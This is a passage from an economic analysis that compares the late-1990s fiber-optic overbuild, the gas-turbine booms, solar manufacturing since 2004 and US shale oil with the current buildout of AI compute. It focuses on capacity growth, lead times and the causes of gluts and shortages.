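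Even the highest of these estimates could not justify what the carriers built, because the carriers also mistakenly applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997, the internet accounted for only 10% of that network's bandwidth. The table projects each kind of traffic at the growth rate Coffman and Odlyzko estimated for it.

| Use of the network | Share, end of 1997 | Yearly multiplier | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 1) |
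|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 2.0x | 1.6 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 1.4x | 1.7 |
| Voice | 45% | 1.1x | 0.7 |
| Total | 100% | – | 4.0 |

Total demand grew about fourfold, while potential capacity grew 500-fold. If Roberts's fourfold annual growth in internet traffic had held for all four years, total demand would have grown about 28-fold. If internet traffic had really doubled every four months, total demand would have grown about 410-fold, and the network would have been roughly the right size.

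### Unlit fiber and the collapse of orders

By late 2001 most of the fiber in the ground was dark, meaning that no equipment was sending light through it. The research firm TeleChoice estimated that 80% of American fiber was dark, according to Channel Futures (2001). TeleGeography, another research firm, estimated that only 10% of fibers carried traffic and that carriers had lit only 10% of the channels in those fibers, or about 1% of all potential channels.

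People often confuse these figures with Merrill Lynch's more famous 3%. That was the bank's March 2001 estimate of how much of the available capacity was carrying traffic, according to Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001). It measures how busy the network was, and the available capacity includes what every network keeps idle for peak hours. Merrill Lynch's estimate for 2002 was 10.7%, according to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*.

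A carrier with plenty of dark fiber could meet new demand by buying electronics, so it had no reason to order more glass. Fiber makers still disputed that there was a glut. They had a point about lit fiber, since TeleChoice found that demand had reached 70% of supply on 14 of 22 major routes, the level at which carriers traditionally light more strands (*Debate rages over fiber glut*, Compound Semiconductor). Carriers also left some fiber dark by design, to save digging later.

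Carriers with so much spare capacity competed by cutting prices. Long-haul lease prices fell by an average of 70% in two years, according to a TeleGeography study cited by Light Reading. The newcomers had expected a slower decline, and many could no longer pay the interest on their debts. Global Crossing and WorldCom were among those that failed. In its business plan, Global Crossing had correctly assumed that traffic would double about once a year, but wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits.

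By February 2002, Corning had idled its fiber plants and laid off 12,000 workers, the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported. Coffman and Odlyzko find that traffic growth was remarkably stable in the years before the crash, from 1997 to 2000, and the phone companies' total revenue was still rising after it. Suppliers suffered most because they sold additions to the network, and a network with years of spare capacity needs few additions. *Words Matter* (TaoSecurity, 2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere.

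The ramp-up therefore ended through overbuilding (adding more capacity than there is demand for when the capacity comes into use). The supply of fiber was larger than ever when the orders stopped. Builders of American gas-fired power plants made a similar mistake in the same years. The growth rates up to 2000 are good evidence of how fast private investors can expand a physical network when credit is easy, but the collapse after 2001 is no evidence about the limits of fiber production.

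### AI finance in 2025–2026

AI companies are also making long commitments based on demand forecasts. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a developer may borrow to build a data center, expecting its chips to stay busy for many years, and that newer chips or a shift in where customers need computing may cut that period short. The loan would then outlast the asset's useful life. The paper compares this to the fiber overbuild.

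Chips become obsolete much faster than fiber. Better multiplexing raised the capacity of fiber already in the ground, whereas better AI chips make installed ones less competitive. A company that overbuilds AI compute therefore cannot wait ten years for demand to catch up. But a chip glut should also be shorter, because owners will eventually retire surplus chips, while surplus fiber could hold prices down for years.

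*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that profitable technology companies with large cash flows are making much of the AI investment, whereas heavily indebted newcomers built much of the fiber. The technology companies are less likely to go bankrupt if they have misjudged demand, but they could still cancel their orders.

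Prices are probably the most useful comparison. Carriers kept ordering scarce fiber while bandwidth prices were falling, a sign that the shortage came from construction plans and not from users. By contrast, the rise in AI chip rental prices in early 2026 suggests that customers are using nearly all the compute available. That rise is weaker evidence about later years, because a large data center ordered in 2026 may not open until 2028, and demand could fall before then. Corning went from sold out to idle plants in about a year.

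## Gas-fired power plants in the United States, 1999–2003, and the turbine shortage since 2024

American power developers built too many gas plants in the same years that the fiber carriers overbuilt. The gas boom is more relevant to AI because the companies that made its turbines now sell to data centers. A gas turbine burns natural gas to spin a shaft, which drives a generator. Three companies make most large gas turbines: GE Vernova (part of General Electric until 2024), Siemens Energy (part of Siemens until 2020) and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan.

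### Open markets and cheap gas

Until the 1990s, regulated utilities built most American power plants and recovered the cost from customers who had no other supplier. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 made it easier for independent companies to own plants and sell electricity wholesale. In 1996 federal regulators ordered utilities to open their transmission lines to competitors, and several states then deregulated their own markets. Independent producers could now build plants and sell the power at market prices, without captive customers to cover the cost.

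Better technology made this look profitable. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, so it turns half or more of the energy in the gas into electricity, compared with about a third in an older steam plant. In 1999, when gas cost about $2.30 per million British thermal units (Btu), a new plant that burned 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour spent about $16 on fuel, while an old plant that burned 10 million spent $23. As long as old plants set the market price, the new plant earned about $7 per megawatt-hour after fuel.

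That $7 margin depended on new plants being scarce. Once developers had built enough of them, these efficient plants would compete mainly with one another, and the price would fall toward their own fuel cost. Developers could see the margin but had no control over how many others were building.

### The wave in gigawatts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes the total capacity of American gas-fired plants at the end of each year. The yearly increase is what developers added minus what owners retired or reclassified.

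| Year | Gas capacity at year-end (GW) | Increase (GW) | Growth of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 195 | – | – |
| 2000 | 220 | 24 | – |
| 2001 | 253 | 33 | 1.4x |
| 2002 | 313 | 60 | 1.8x |
| 2003 | 355 | 43 | 0.7x |
| 2004 | 371 | 16 | 0.4x |
| 2005 | 383 | 12 | 0.8x |

In the mid-1990s the United States added only around 5 GW of gas capacity a year, so the 2002 peak was roughly ten times that. The annual increase itself grew about 1.6x a year between 2000 and 2002. Total gas capacity grew much more slowly, by 24% even in 2002, because the country already had a large fleet of gas plants.

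American installations probably grew faster than the world's turbine factories. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 had cut orders in Asia, and American buyers took a much larger share of world output than before. One group of buyers can expand faster than the factories while others buy less, but the world as a whole cannot.

### From turbine slot to running plant

Developers first had to secure a turbine, and by 2000 the wait was several years. The largest independent power producers ordered in bulk, often before they had sites. They paid deposits to reserve production slots, which became valuable enough to resell. Manufacturers responded by adding shifts, buying more parts from outside suppliers and building standard models in series. Revenue at General Electric's power division rose from roughly $15 billion in 2000 to $23 billion in 2002, although those figures include services and the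 increase reflects higher prices as well as more turbines.

While they waited, developers could apply for an air-pollution permit and arrange connections to a gas pipeline and the grid. Building a combined-cycle plant then took about two years. A simple-cycle plant, which has no steam turbine and usually runs only when demand peaks, could be ready within a year. Because of these delays, many of the plants that opened in 2002 and 2003 were ones developers had decided to build in 1999 and 2000, when electricity prices were rising.

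### Canceled orders and idle plants

By 2002 the margins had shrunk because new plants were competing with one another and gas was becoming expensive. Gas averaged about $5.50 per million Btu in 2003, more than twice the 1999 price, so coal plants were often cheaper to run.

Enron, the largest energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its collapse made lenders and credit-rating agencies suspicious of every company with a similar business, though it did not cause the glut. Many developers had funded construction with short-term loans that they now struggled to refinance. They canceled turbine orders, paid penalties and sold unused machines at a discount. NRG Energy and Mirant, two large independent producers, filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005.

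The plants survived, usually under new owners, but stood idle much of the time for years. In 2008, American combined-cycle plants generated about 40% of what they could have by running nonstop, according to the EIA. By 2022, after the shale boom made gas cheap again, the figure had risen to 57%.

Turbine makers suffered a second slump in the 2010s, when wind and solar power took much of the market. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large gas turbines a year, while demand was heading for about 110. General Electric had bought the French company Alstom's energy business in 2015, and the deal led to a $23 billion write-down, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*. In late 2017 General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division. The executives running these companies in 2026 are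 more likely to have been managers during this slump than during the one of 2002.

### The second surge

Turbine orders rose sharply again after 2024 as data centers, new factories and electrification increased demand for power. GE Vernova counts firm orders and slot reservations together as gigawatts under contract. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 GW at the end of September 2025, and GE Vernova's *1Q 2026 Financial Results & Outlook* (2026) reported 83 GW at the end of 2025 and 100 GW in March 2026. By the end of September 2026 the total was 122 GW, nearly double the figure a year earlier, and the company expected at least 130 GW by year-end, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026).

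About half of the gigawatts under contract at the end of 2025 were slot reservations, which customers had not yet turned into orders. The contracted total is therefore a good measure of how many buyers are waiting but a weaker guide to how many turbines they will eventually buy.

The other turbine makers also have large backlogs. Jaffe (2026) reported in August that Siemens Energy had booked 15 GW in a quarter, bringing its backlog to 69 GW, and that Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines on order. Adding the 116 GW that GE Vernova had under contract at the time gives a total of 220 GW, which is rough because the three companies do not count the same things.

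ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reported that GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 GW of turbines in the first nine months of 2026. Its total under contract rose by 39 GW over the same period. If no customers canceled, it delivered about 13 GW, a quarter of what it sold.

Delivery times lengthened as a result. In April 2026 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, put lead times at about three years and said that about 10 GW remained unsold for 2029 and 2030 combined, according to MarketBeat. By July the company was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). A plant starts up some time after its turbine arrives, so a data center developer who reserved a new large turbine in late 2026 might not have power from it until 2032.

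Turbine prices have risen steeply. GE Vernova first raised its prices substantially in May 2024 and kept raising them through 2025. It expected its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews.

### More turbines from the same factories

In its *2025 Investor Update* (2025), GE Vernova said it aimed to raise output to an annual rate of 20 GW by the third quarter of 2026 and 24 GW in 2028, using its two existing gas turbine factories. That is growth of about 1.1x a year from 2026 to 2028.

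Half of the extra 4 GW was to come from Belfort in France, where GE Vernova could make more of an older 90-megawatt turbine without new investment. These turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity, but customers want them as a stopgap until larger ones arrive. The other half was to come from Greenville, South Carolina, where the company was installing about 400 new machines over 2025 and 2026 and had negotiated a labor contract that allowed normal shifts on weekends.

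Most of the machines would be in place by the end of 2026, but output would not reach 24 GW until 2028 because suppliers also had to expand. Adding shifts raises output only once, as it did in the wartime aircraft plants, and Strazik said there was little more to gain from it.

The other two makers are expanding too. Siemens Energy said in February 2026 that it would invest $1 billion to make turbines and grid equipment in the United States. Mitsubishi said in 2025 that it aimed to double its turbine output within about two years, a much faster increase than GE Vernova planned, though from a smaller base.

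### Do turbine makers fear another glut?

A common explanation for the shortage is that turbine makers remember the bust and refuse to build factories that may soon stand empty. GE Vernova's spending fits this explanation. In December 2025 it expected to invest $10 billion in plants, equipment and research between 2025 and 2028, and to have at least $22 billion in cash left over. The largest share of a recent $1 billion increase in planned capital spending went to grid equipment. The board raised the limit on share buybacks from $6 billion to $10 billion in December 2025, and to $20 billion in October 2026.

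Strazik also put off a decision on further expansion. He said GE Vernova would have to invest more if the world kept ordering about 80 GW of turbines a year into the mid-2030s, but that this would be a discussion for "18 plus months from now".

His stated reason had more to do with maintenance than with a glut. Turbines need major repairs four or five years after delivery, and those repairs use many of the same parts and factories as new turbines. GE Vernova had assumed that servicing would absorb some of its new capacity by the middle of the next decade. The company has less reason to fear idle factories than it did in 2002, because they can make spare parts if orders for new turbines fall.

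Strazik's forecasts also sound optimistic. In September 2026 he said that 2030–2040 would be an "even better decade" for the company than the current one, according to Asianet Newsable's *GEV Stock Gains After CEO Signals ‘Durable Demand’* (2026). This is weak evidence, because chief executives have an incentive to sound optimistic to investors.

High profits from scarcity could discourage turbine makers from expanding, just as fear of another bust like 2002's could. *KI-Stromhunger* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's chief financial officer attributed the company's improving margins partly to favorable prices and disciplined order-taking. A company that can raise prices by half in a year has little incentive to end the shortage quickly.

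Customers may also be unable to use many more turbines. GE Vernova (2026) said in March that some customers were still arranging construction contractors and fuel. Others are waiting for permits or grid connections.

GE Vernova expanded cautiously, but the evidence does not show that memory of the bust was the main reason. The company also became less cautious over time. By July 2026 it was planning for 30 GW a year, up from the 24 GW it had announced seven months earlier.

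### Deposits and long contracts

Buyers have tried to reduce the makers' risk by paying early. GE Vernova raised its forecast for 2025 cash flow mainly because of larger down payments on orders and slot reservations. Its free cash flow was $5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $0.7 billion a year earlier. Zonebourse reported that analysts at Bernstein questioned whether this could last, because much of the increase came from working capital, which includes customers' advance payments.

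A deposit compensates a turbine maker for a canceled order, but not for a factory that has no orders five years later. In the first boom, many buyers paid deposits and cancellation fees, and the makers still faced years of weak sales.

GE Vernova has therefore asked the largest technology companies to guarantee minimum purchases for 2031–2035. It had signed no such agreement by December 2025 but expected at least two during 2026. These contracts would help show why turbine makers have been cautious. Guaranteed orders should lead to new factories if the makers mainly fear a glut, but would change output much less if they are protecting high prices or if power plant construction is the real limit.

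### The old peak and present output

American gas-fired capacity grew by about 60 GW in 2002, its best year. In a combined-cycle plant the steam turbine supplies about a third of the power, so the plants that opened that year needed between 40 and 60 GW of gas turbines. That is two to three times the annual output that GE Vernova, the largest maker, was aiming for worldwide in late 2026.

The United States has previously built gas plants on the scale that AI may require. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that AI will need 75 to 100 GW of new generating capacity by 2030, mostly fueled by gas. American developers added about 160 GW between 2000 and 2003. But turbine makers had expanded before then and foreign demand was weak, and neither is true for a company that wants a large turbine in 2026.

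AI companies can still get more turbines by outbidding others. In December 2025 the largest data center operators accounted for only about 10% of GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog, but the company expected them to place about a third of new orders. Under its December plan, GE Vernova would make roughly 90 GW of turbines from 2027 to 2030. If these operators received a third of them, they would get about 30 GW. Utilities will use some of the rest to supply data centers through the grid.

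The Institute for Progress, a technology policy research group, has argued that on-site generation is the most practical way to power large American data centers soon, because new transmission lines and grid connections can take ten years. It said gas turbines could readily provide hundreds of megawatts at a site. For developers without a reserved production slot, long waits for turbines now remove much of that speed advantage, at least for the largest and most efficient machines. Smaller turbines and engines can supply some of the power instead, usually at a higher fuel cost.

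## Solar manufacturing since 2004

Several times since 2004, solar manufacturers have built far more factories than they needed to meet demand, lost money and then built more. By contrast, in late 2025 GE Vernova planned to grow turbine output only about 1.1x a year, although customers were already waiting years for delivery. Solar manufacturing shows how fast an industry can grow when its factories are cheap and easy to copy.

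### Growth from 1 to 698 gigawatts a year

The solar industry rates photovoltaic panels by peak output, which they reach only in strong sun. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), a yearly count by the International Energy Agency's solar program (IEA PVPS), estimates that the world's 2,974 GW of panels could generate about 3,378 terawatt-hours a year. That averages about 13% of their peak output, so a gigawatt of solar supplies much less electricity than a gigawatt of gas turbines running most of the time.

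The table shows how much solar capacity the world installed each year, not the cumulative total. The 2004 figure is approximate, and the others come from IEA PVPS.

| Period | Installed in first year (GW) | Installed in last year (GW) | Average yearly multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | about 1 | 17 | 1.6x | 18 months |
| 2010–2020 | 17 | 146 | 1.2x | 39 months |
| 2020–2023 | 146 | 465 | 1.5x | 22 months |
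| 2023–2025 | 465 | 698 | 1.2x | 41 months |

Annual solar installations grew more than 600-fold in 21 years, or about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed AI compute grew 2.7x in 2025. At that rate, the same increase would take about six and a half years.

Growth was uneven as the industry got larger. The fastest year after 2010 was 2023, when annual installations grew 1.9x from a base of 242 GW. China installed 277 GW that year, more than the whole world installed in 2022. Growth then fell to 1.3x in 2024 and 1.2x in 2025. The annual increase also shrank, from 223 GW in 2023 to 96 GW in 2025, so the larger base only partly explains the slowdown.

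The most recent figures are uncertain. The 698 GW for 2025 includes an expert estimate of 90 GW added to reported installations. Most of this is a correction for China, which often reports how much power a solar farm can send to the grid, usually less than the total rating of its panels. Growth from 2024 to 2025 is 1.10x using the lower counts for both years, instead of 1.16x. The IEA's own count for 2025 was just over 600 GW, which brought total capacity to about 2,800 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

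Dollar investment can be a misleading measure of the solar industry's growth. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) reports that investment in solar fell 11.5% in 2025 while new capacity rose by more than 15%.

Solar's growth has also come almost entirely from making more panels. A typical panel's efficiency has risen by only about 2% a year since 2004. In solar's best years, the number of panels therefore grew faster than the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers, which grew 1.6x a year.

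### From polysilicon to panel

Most panels use silicon. The production chain has five stages, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaics Supply Chain Review Report* (2022) gives China's share of world capacity at each.

| Stage | What the factory does | China's share, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | Refines silicon to very high purity | 72% |
| Ingot | Melts polysilicon and grows it into large crystals | 98% |
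| Wafer | Slices the crystals into thin sheets | 97% |
| Cell | Treats the wafers so that light produces a current | 81% |
| Module (panel) | Connects the cells and seals them behind glass | 77% |

Polysilicon has the longest lead time. A new plant is a large chemical works and has typically taken two to three years to build. Ingot, wafer and cell factories usually take one to two years, while a company that already has a building can start a module line within months. These figures are rough, but they fit the one to three years that the IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2023* gives for factories making mass-produced clean energy equipment.

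American manufacturers expanded in the order these lead times suggest. *Solar Photovoltaic (PV) Manufacturing Expansions in the United States, 2017–2019* (Smith, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2021) studied companies that wanted to open factories quickly and benefit from new tariffs on imports. About a third of the planned capacity was to go into vacant buildings to save time. The paper projected that module capacity would rise from 2.2 to 7.7 GW a year, but silicon cell capacity only from 0.2 to 0.5 GW. Some companies said that cell factories took too much time and money.

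The same happened after Congress passed large subsidies in 2022. pv magazine's *The current state of U.S. polysilicon production* (2025) reports that American module manufacturing had grown fivefold by early 2025, or about 1.9x a year. PV Tech's *US PV manufacturing* found that investors were still funding the later stages of production, which already had spare capacity, while the earlier stages remained short of funding. A country can expand module assembly very quickly if it can import the cells.

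### The polysilicon shortage of 2005–2008

In the early 2000s, solar companies got much of their silicon from the chip industry's scrap and surplus. About seven companies made nearly all the world's polysilicon, mainly for chipmakers, and these producers had recently struggled with excess capacity.

Demand then jumped in Germany, which guaranteed owners of new panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years and made these terms more generous in 2004. German households and investors ordered panels much faster than polysilicon producers could expand.

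Polysilicon cost roughly $30 a kilogram in 2004. By 2008 the price for immediate delivery had passed $400. Most buyers paid much less because they had long-term contracts, but producers could demand large advance payments and commitments of up to ten years. The advance payments helped fund new plants.

A higher price could not make the new polysilicon plants open much sooner. The standard process turns silicon into a gas, purifies the gas and slowly deposits the silicon on hot rods. New producers had to build a plant and then learn to reach the required purity.

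Solar production grew quickly despite the severe silicon shortage. World cell output rose from about 1.2 GW in 2004 to about 7 GW in 2008, more than 1.5x a year. Companies had several ways to use less silicon per watt. Cell makers cut thinner wafers, and First Solar, an American company, avoided the shortage by making panels from cadmium telluride instead of silicon, depositing it directly on glass.

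New polysilicon plants in the United States, Europe, South Korea and China opened around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. Spain, the largest solar market that year, also capped its subsidies. Polysilicon for immediate delivery cost around $60 a kilogram by the end of 2009 and less than $20 by the end of 2012.

Buyers with long-term contracts now had to pay far more than the market price, and many renegotiated or defaulted. In 2016 an American court ordered a subsidiary of the German panel maker SolarWorld to pay the polysilicon producer Hemlock almost $800 million. GE Vernova is asking technology companies for similar commitments, and their value depends on whether the companies can still pay after prices fall.

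A second shortage began in 2021. The IEA's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022) found that factories could make at least twice as many wafers, cells and modules as the market needed, but polysilicon was scarce and its price had quadrupled in a year. Panel prices rose only about 20%, because polysilicon is a small part of a panel's cost. Installations still grew 1.4x in 2022, and another wave of new plants then ended the shortage.

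### How China expanded

Chinese companies entered the industry mainly as exporters to Germany and other subsidized European markets. Suntech, the best known of the early ones, began in Wuxi in 2001 with money from local state-backed investors. After it and its rivals showed that the business could grow, other local governments offered cheap land, tax breaks and help with loans to attract solar factories. In 2010 the state-owned China Development Bank promised solar manufacturers tens of billions of dollars in credit, though they drew little of it.

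The first Chinese solar manufacturers bought much of their equipment from Europe and the United States, often as complete production lines, so they could start making cells without inventing the process. Chinese equipment makers then copied the machines, made them cheaper and standardized the lines, so each new factory could be built largely to the same design as the last. By 2022 the world's ten largest suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment were all Chinese, according to the IEA.

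Suppliers clustered near the factories, especially in the provinces around Shanghai, so module makers there could buy glass, aluminum frames and cells locally. American manufacturers had to import many of these parts, which the U.S. Department of Energy estimates added about 11% to their costs in 2020. Overall, American silicon modules cost 30–40% more to make than Chinese ones.

Cheap electricity also helped, especially for polysilicon, where power makes up more than 40% of the production cost. Much of the polysilicon production moved to Xinjiang, which has cheap coal power. Reports of forced labor there led the United States to pass a law in 2021 that bars products from Xinjiang unless the importer can show they were made without forced labor.

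Chinese manufacturers kept expanding through long periods of poor profits. After the European market weakened in 2011, prices collapsed, and both Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary and the German manufacturer Q-Cells became insolvent. China responded by subsidizing solar power at home, which gave the surviving factories a new market. Local governments often tried to keep failing plants open to protect jobs and tax revenue.

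The state only partly planned this expansion. Private companies also competed fiercely, and any company that limited its expansion to protect prices risked losing customers to a rival with a newer factory. The three main turbine makers do not face the same threat, because a new competitor would need many years to design a large turbine and win customers' trust.

### Overcapacity since 2023

In 2022 the world's solar manufacturing capacity grew by 40% to about 640 GW a year, with 90% of the increase in China, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV manufacturing capacity could meet deployment needs in 2030*. Chinese companies could often open a new cell or module factory within about a year. One LONGi plant in Taizhou had a capacity of 38 GW, as much as the world installed in 2013.

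Factories produced only about 260 GW of panels in 2022, or about 40% of their capacity at the end of the year. This overstates how idle they were, because some had only just opened. Measured against the average of capacity at the start and end of the year, utilization was about 47%.

More factories opened during the boom of 2023, and panel prices in China fell by more than 60% from their level early that year. IEA PVPS puts manufacturers' combined losses since early 2024 at nearly $5 billion. Its experts estimate that the world would have to install about 1,000 GW a year to use the existing factories. Installations in 2025 were about 70% of that.

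The slower growth of 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how fast the industry can build factories. IEA PVPS reports that, in a growing number of countries, the main obstacles are now permits, grid connections and the risk that solar farms will produce power when nobody needs it. In the United States, large solar farms were also held back by shortages of electrical equipment, some of which data centers need too.

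China's government has tried to slow the expansion without letting the industry collapse. In late 2024 it told manufacturers to fund at least 30% of the cost of new projects with their own capital. It also cut the tax rebate on solar exports from 13% to 9%, and the main manufacturers agreed to limit production. In 2025 China's leaders began a wider campaign against what they call "involution", competition so intense that nobody profits, and officials pressed solar companies to stop selling below cost. Large polysilicon producers planned a joint fund to buy and close about a third of polysilicon capacity.

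IEA PVPS found that limits on production helped steady prices around the start of 2025, but overcapacity and losses continued through the year. Factory closures may also lead to the next shortage. In June 2025, Bernreuter Research warned that China could run short of polysilicon by 2028, according to PV Tech's *Fab & Facilities*.

Solar manufacturers overbuilt and lost money, but their output kept rising because cheap panels attracted new buyers, including households and businesses in Pakistan. In fiber, overbuilding ended in a collapse of orders. Cheaper AI compute would probably attract new users, as cheap panels did, though nobody knows how many.

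### Forecasts that solar overtook

In 2009 the IEA projected that the world would have 244 GW of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early, and ended the year with 308 GW. The projection implied that total capacity would grow about 1.12x a year from 2009, but actual capacity grew an average of 1.33x a year between 2010 and 2025.

The IEA's later numbers were also too low. Its 2022 report on supply chains said annual installations would have to reach 630 GW by 2030 for the world to be on track for net-zero emissions by 2050. This was a target rather than a forecast, and it seemed ambitious at the time. IEA PVPS counts 698 GW in 2025, five years ahead of the target date, but the IEA's own count is lower, so it is unclear whether the world had quite reached 630 GW.

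Forecasters made a similar mistake about costs. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine research teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and no projection reached 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade.

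Many of these models included a learning curve, but their builders set a minimum cost for solar and a maximum speed at which countries could install it. Way and colleagues found that real costs repeatedly fell below these minimums, and they know of no evidence for setting the minimums. A 2010 forecast that used a simple learning curve was much more accurate.

Solar therefore shows the risk of setting a growth limit by intuition. But solar has also been unusually successful, which is partly why people cite it. Way and colleagues point out that the cost of most technologies stays roughly constant after inflation, and that nuclear power has become more expensive. Fiber carriers made the opposite mistake and expected far too much growth. A forecaster cannot tell from the solar record which mistake is more likely for AI.

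### Solar factories and chip factories

Both industries start with polysilicon, though chips require a purer form. After that, their factories have little in common.

Solar factories are modular, so a company can add one production line at a time and sell its output while it builds the next. Smith and colleagues found that planned American factories cost between $20 million and $330 million for each gigawatt of yearly module capacity, though some of the higher figures include cell production. A leading-edge chip fab costs around $20 billion and takes four to five years to bring into production. China invested a little more than $50 billion in solar manufacturing in the decade or so after 2011, according to the IEA, and that sum would pay for two or three such fabs.

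Small defects also matter less in solar cells than in chips. A solar cell with a small defect usually still works but produces slightly less power. A chip contains billions of transistors, and a single defect can disable part or all of it. A new solar manufacturer can therefore sell imperfect panels at a discount while it improves, but a new chipmaker may have almost no working chips to sell.

The supply of machines is probably the most important difference. Solar companies could expand quickly because many suppliers sold similar equipment, and Chinese firms learned to make all of it. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits, and it relies on specialized suppliers. Chinese companies have not been able to copy those machines, despite heavy state support.

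Even in solar, polysilicon production was difficult to expand and took years to catch up when demand jumped. The polysilicon shortages are therefore a better guide to AI chips than the rapid growth of module assembly, although cell makers could make more cells from the same silicon more easily than AI companies can reduce their need for memory. Module assembly is more like installing finished chips in servers, work for which many companies can add production lines quickly if they have the parts.

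## American shale oil, 2010–2014

After 2010, American oil companies expanded in even smaller steps than solar companies, which can add one production line at a time. A shale well cost around $9 million and could be producing within months. By 2014, US oil output was 3.3 million barrels a day higher than in 2010. Then the price of oil collapsed, and most of the drilling stopped.

### How a shale well works

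Shale and similar rocks can hold a lot of oil, but they are so dense that it barely flows through them. The industry calls this tight oil. To reach it, a company drills straight down to the oil-bearing layer and then horizontally through it. In the next step, hydraulic fracturing, a second crew pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure, one stretch of the well at a time. The pressure cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so that oil can flow out. By 2012 a typical well in the Bakken, a formation mostly under North Dakota, ran 10,000 feet horizontally and had 30 fractured stretches, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook Supplement* (2013).

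EIA estimates that the United States already had 23,000 fractured wells in 2000, but they supplied less than 2% of its oil. By 2015, about 300,000 such wells supplied half of the country's oil.

### Fast growth in a small part of the total

The table shows average output in millions of barrels a day. The totals come from *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*, an EIA data table, and the growth columns use unrounded figures.

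| Year | All US crude oil | Growth | Tight oil | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.5 | – | 0.8 | – |
| 2011 | 5.6 | 1.03x | about 1.2 | 1.5x |
| 2012 | 6.5 | 1.15x | 2.3 | 1.9x |
| 2013 | 7.5 | 1.15x | about 3.1 | 1.4x |
| 2014 | 8.8 | 1.17x | about 4.3 | 1.4x |

The 2010 figure for tight oil comes from EIA's *Tight oil production in Permian drives growth in onshore U.S. Lower 48* (2025). EIA's *Tight oil-driven production growth reduces need for U.S. oil imports* (2014) gives tight oil's share of the total as 35% in 2012, and its *Tight oil expected to make up most of U.S. oil production increase* (2017) gives average tight oil output as 4.9 million barrels a day in 2015. Subtracting tight oil from the total leaves 4.7 million barrels a day of other oil in 2010, 4.2 million in 2012 and 4.5 million in 2015. The figures marked "about" are estimates that assume this other output changed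 evenly between those years. The 2013 estimate may be slightly high, since Oil & Gas Journal (2014) reported an EIA figure of 3.2 million for the last quarter alone.

From 2010 to 2014, tight oil production grew about 1.5x a year, doubling roughly every 20 months. Total U.S. oil output grew 1.12x a year, enough to double in six years. Even that was exceptional for such a large industry. In 2014, output rose by more barrels than in any other year since records began in 1900, and by the largest percentage since 1940 (Doggett 2015, *U.S. oil production growth in 2014 was largest in more than 100 years*).

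Daily oil output reflects the capacity of every working well, so its closest AI equivalent is the compute stock, which grew 3x in 2025. Tight oil output grew more slowly than that even in 2012.

Forecasters expected much less oil. In early 2012 EIA projected total output of 6.7 million barrels a day in 2020, a level the country passed in 2013. Its full outlook that June projected that eight tight-oil formations would produce 1.23 million barrels a day in 2035. Figures in Petroleum News' *EIA report* (2012) show that two of them, the Bakken and the Eagle Ford in Texas, were already producing about 1.13 million together in April 2012. Most of the data behind the outlook dated from 2010 or earlier, a serious problem when output is doubling in under two years. Newer data helped, but EIA's February 2013 forecast of 7.8 million barrels a day for 2014 was still almost a million too low.

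### Thousands of companies and a five-week well

In 2012 each rig in the Bakken region drilled about ten wells a year. Fracturing and connecting each well took more time, but a company could usually start selling oil within a few months of hiring a rig. A leading-edge chip fab costs as much as 2,200 shale wells and produces nothing for years, whereas a company drilling that many wells would earn money from the first before it had drilled most of the others.

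Short lead times also made each decision less risky. A company could drill a few wells, see how much oil they produced and decide whether to drill more. IPAA (2016), the trade association of independent American producers, counted 18,487 companies in exploration and production in 2012. Most were small, and nobody had to coordinate them. If one held back to protect prices, its neighbors would keep drilling.

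Many of the rigs used to drill for tight oil already existed. Shale gas had become so plentiful that its price fell sharply by 2012, and companies moved rigs and crews from gas to oil. The average number of rigs drilling for gas fell from roughly 940 in 2010 to 330 in 2014, while the number drilling for oil rose from 590 to 1,530, so former gas rigs could account for up to two-thirds of the increase. Tight oil could grow quickly partly because it used only a small share of a large industry's equipment. AI chip designers have the same advantage with advanced wafers, but not with memory.

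High oil prices and cheap debt paid for the drilling. American benchmark crude averaged about $95 a barrel from 2011 to 2014, and interest rates were close to zero. Resilience's independent analysis *Will the Bakken “Red Queen” Have to Run Faster?* (2013) found that 70–75% of the Bakken wells it studied would at least break even at $90 a barrel. Many companies spent more on drilling than they earned from oil, and borrowed the difference.

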